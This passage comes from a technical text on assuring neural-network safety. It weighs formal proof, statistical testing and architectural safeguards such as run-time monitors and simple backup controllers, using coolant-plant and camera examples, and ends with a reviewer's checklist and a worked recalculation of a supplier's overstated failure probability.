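### What counts as a demonstration

None of these documents settles whether an assessor should ask for a proof, statistical evidence, or a system that stays safe when the network fails.

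Katz and colleagues, who built the first dedicated solver for ReLU networks, favour formal proof, as does the ForMuLA project. Their best argument is that samples can miss a violation, as a million random readings of the example network would miss a failed second sensor. A proof covers every case in its perturbation set, and it can support claims of failure rates too low for any test to demonstrate. Critics reply that the proven properties are narrow. For example, a proof that no pixel change of two brightness levels alters the answer does not show that the network recognises a pedestrian in the rain.

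Webb and colleagues argue for statistical evidence, and Zhao does the same for systems that nobody is attacking. If practically every neural network that processes camera images has some counterexample, requiring a complete proof would rule out even those that make roads safer. Regulators accept risks expressed as rates, and sampling estimates the failure rate directly for a network of any size. However, the estimate is only as good as the assumed distribution, and sampling still can't measure the lowest rates.

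Others prefer to protect the system through its architecture. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha proposed letting a complex controller act only while a simple, well-understood one could still return the system to safety. This design tolerates any failure of the network, so engineers can concentrate their proofs and tests on the simple controller and the switching logic. It is consistent with Zhao's point that safety is a property of systems and with the AI Act's acceptance of backup plans.

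A run-time monitor, a program that checks the network during operation, can greatly reduce the sum. Suppose it detects 99% of the demands in the unanalysed region and hands them to a backup that fails once in 10,000 demands. The region's contribution falls from 0.01 to about 0.0001. Almost all of what remains comes from demands that the monitor misses, so improving the monitor would help far more than improving the backup.

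An output monitor for the coolant example could replace any y below 0.1 with 0.1. This guarantees y > 0 without any analysis of the network, and it is hard to improve on for a requirement this simple. But if the second sensor sticks at 1.5 when the true values are (1, 0.1), the network returns 2.5 instead of 0.2, and the monitor leaves the output unchanged because it is above 0.1.

An input monitor checks whether the system is still inside the analysed region. The coolant plant is safe if both true values are above 0.3, but the monitor receives only readings, which may be 0.3 too high. It must therefore accept only readings above 0.6, so it would reject the nominal reading (1, 0.5). Monitoring is harder for camera images because no simple rule separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The monitor is often another network, which needs its own evidence.

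Multiplying the failure probabilities of the network and the backup is valid only if they fail independently, and demands that are difficult for one tend to be difficult for the other. If the backup reads the same second sensor as the example network, both fail when that sensor drops out. Littlewood and John Rushby (2012) found a safer calculation for a backup simple enough that it may have no defects. They multiply the failure probability of the complex channel, here the network, by the probability that the backup has any defect. If the network fails once in 10,000 demands, and the evidence supports a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup is defective, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most 1 in 10 million. The calculation covers only design defects, so hardware faults and shared sensors need separate treatment.

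For a network with a few physical inputs and a requirement that can be written as a formula, proof seems the strongest of these options, because the perturbation set can match the real errors. For a camera network with a very low target failure rate, architecture is hard to avoid, since neither proofs nor tests cover nearly enough of its operation. However, architecture helps only where a simple backup exists, as when an aircraft on approach can climb away and try again. A car on a motorway has no equally simple backup when its camera network is unreliable.

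### A reviewer's checklist

Most weaknesses in a robustness report are omissions, and many of them leave recognisable traces in the text.

| The report must state | How an omission typically shows |
|---|---|
| The hazard, and how the requirement follows from it | A robustness percentage with no named consequence |
| The unit of every failure rate | "10^−5" without "per reading", "per demand" or "per hour" |
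| The norm, the limit for each input and the origin of each limit | A round ε that also appears in research papers |
| Which disturbances the analysis combined | Separate results for noise, blur and weight errors only |
| The operational profile and the age of its data | Shares of the test set used as shares of operation |
| Results and thresholds for each region | One overall average, or regions that the authors drew after seeing the results |
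| Numbers proven, violated and unresolved | "No counterexample found" presented as a proof |
| Whether the method is sound, and the program's version and settings | "Verified" used for a search or a sampled bound |
| Sample size, violations, distribution and confidence | A failure rate of zero with no upper limit |
| The exact weights and the device's arithmetic | Results for a 32-bit model when the device uses 8 bits |
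| Assumptions outside the network, and who maintains them | A recalibration interval that appears in no maintenance plan |
| Events that end the validity of the results | No mention of retraining or of monitoring in operation |

It matters whether a bound is stated per reading or per hour. At ten readings a second, a bound of 10^−5 per reading allows 0.36 violations an hour, and a target of 10^−9 per hour requires a bound below 3 × 10^−14 per reading.

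A reviewer can often recalculate the claimed failure probability from the numbers in the report. Suppose a supplier has proven 950 of 1,000 independent test inputs robust, and has drawn 200 random disturbances around each of the other 50 without a violation. The supplier treats these as 10,000 successful samples, which gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the failure probability for unproven inputs. Multiplying this by their 5% share of the test inputs, the supplier claims an overall failure probability below 1.5 × 10^−5. But disturbances around the same input are not independent evidence about new inputs. Counting only one disturbance for each of the 50 inputs raises the upper limit for unproven inputs to 5.8%. Such inputs could also make up as much as 6.3% of those encountered in operation. The product is about 0.0037, nearly 250 times the supplier's figure.
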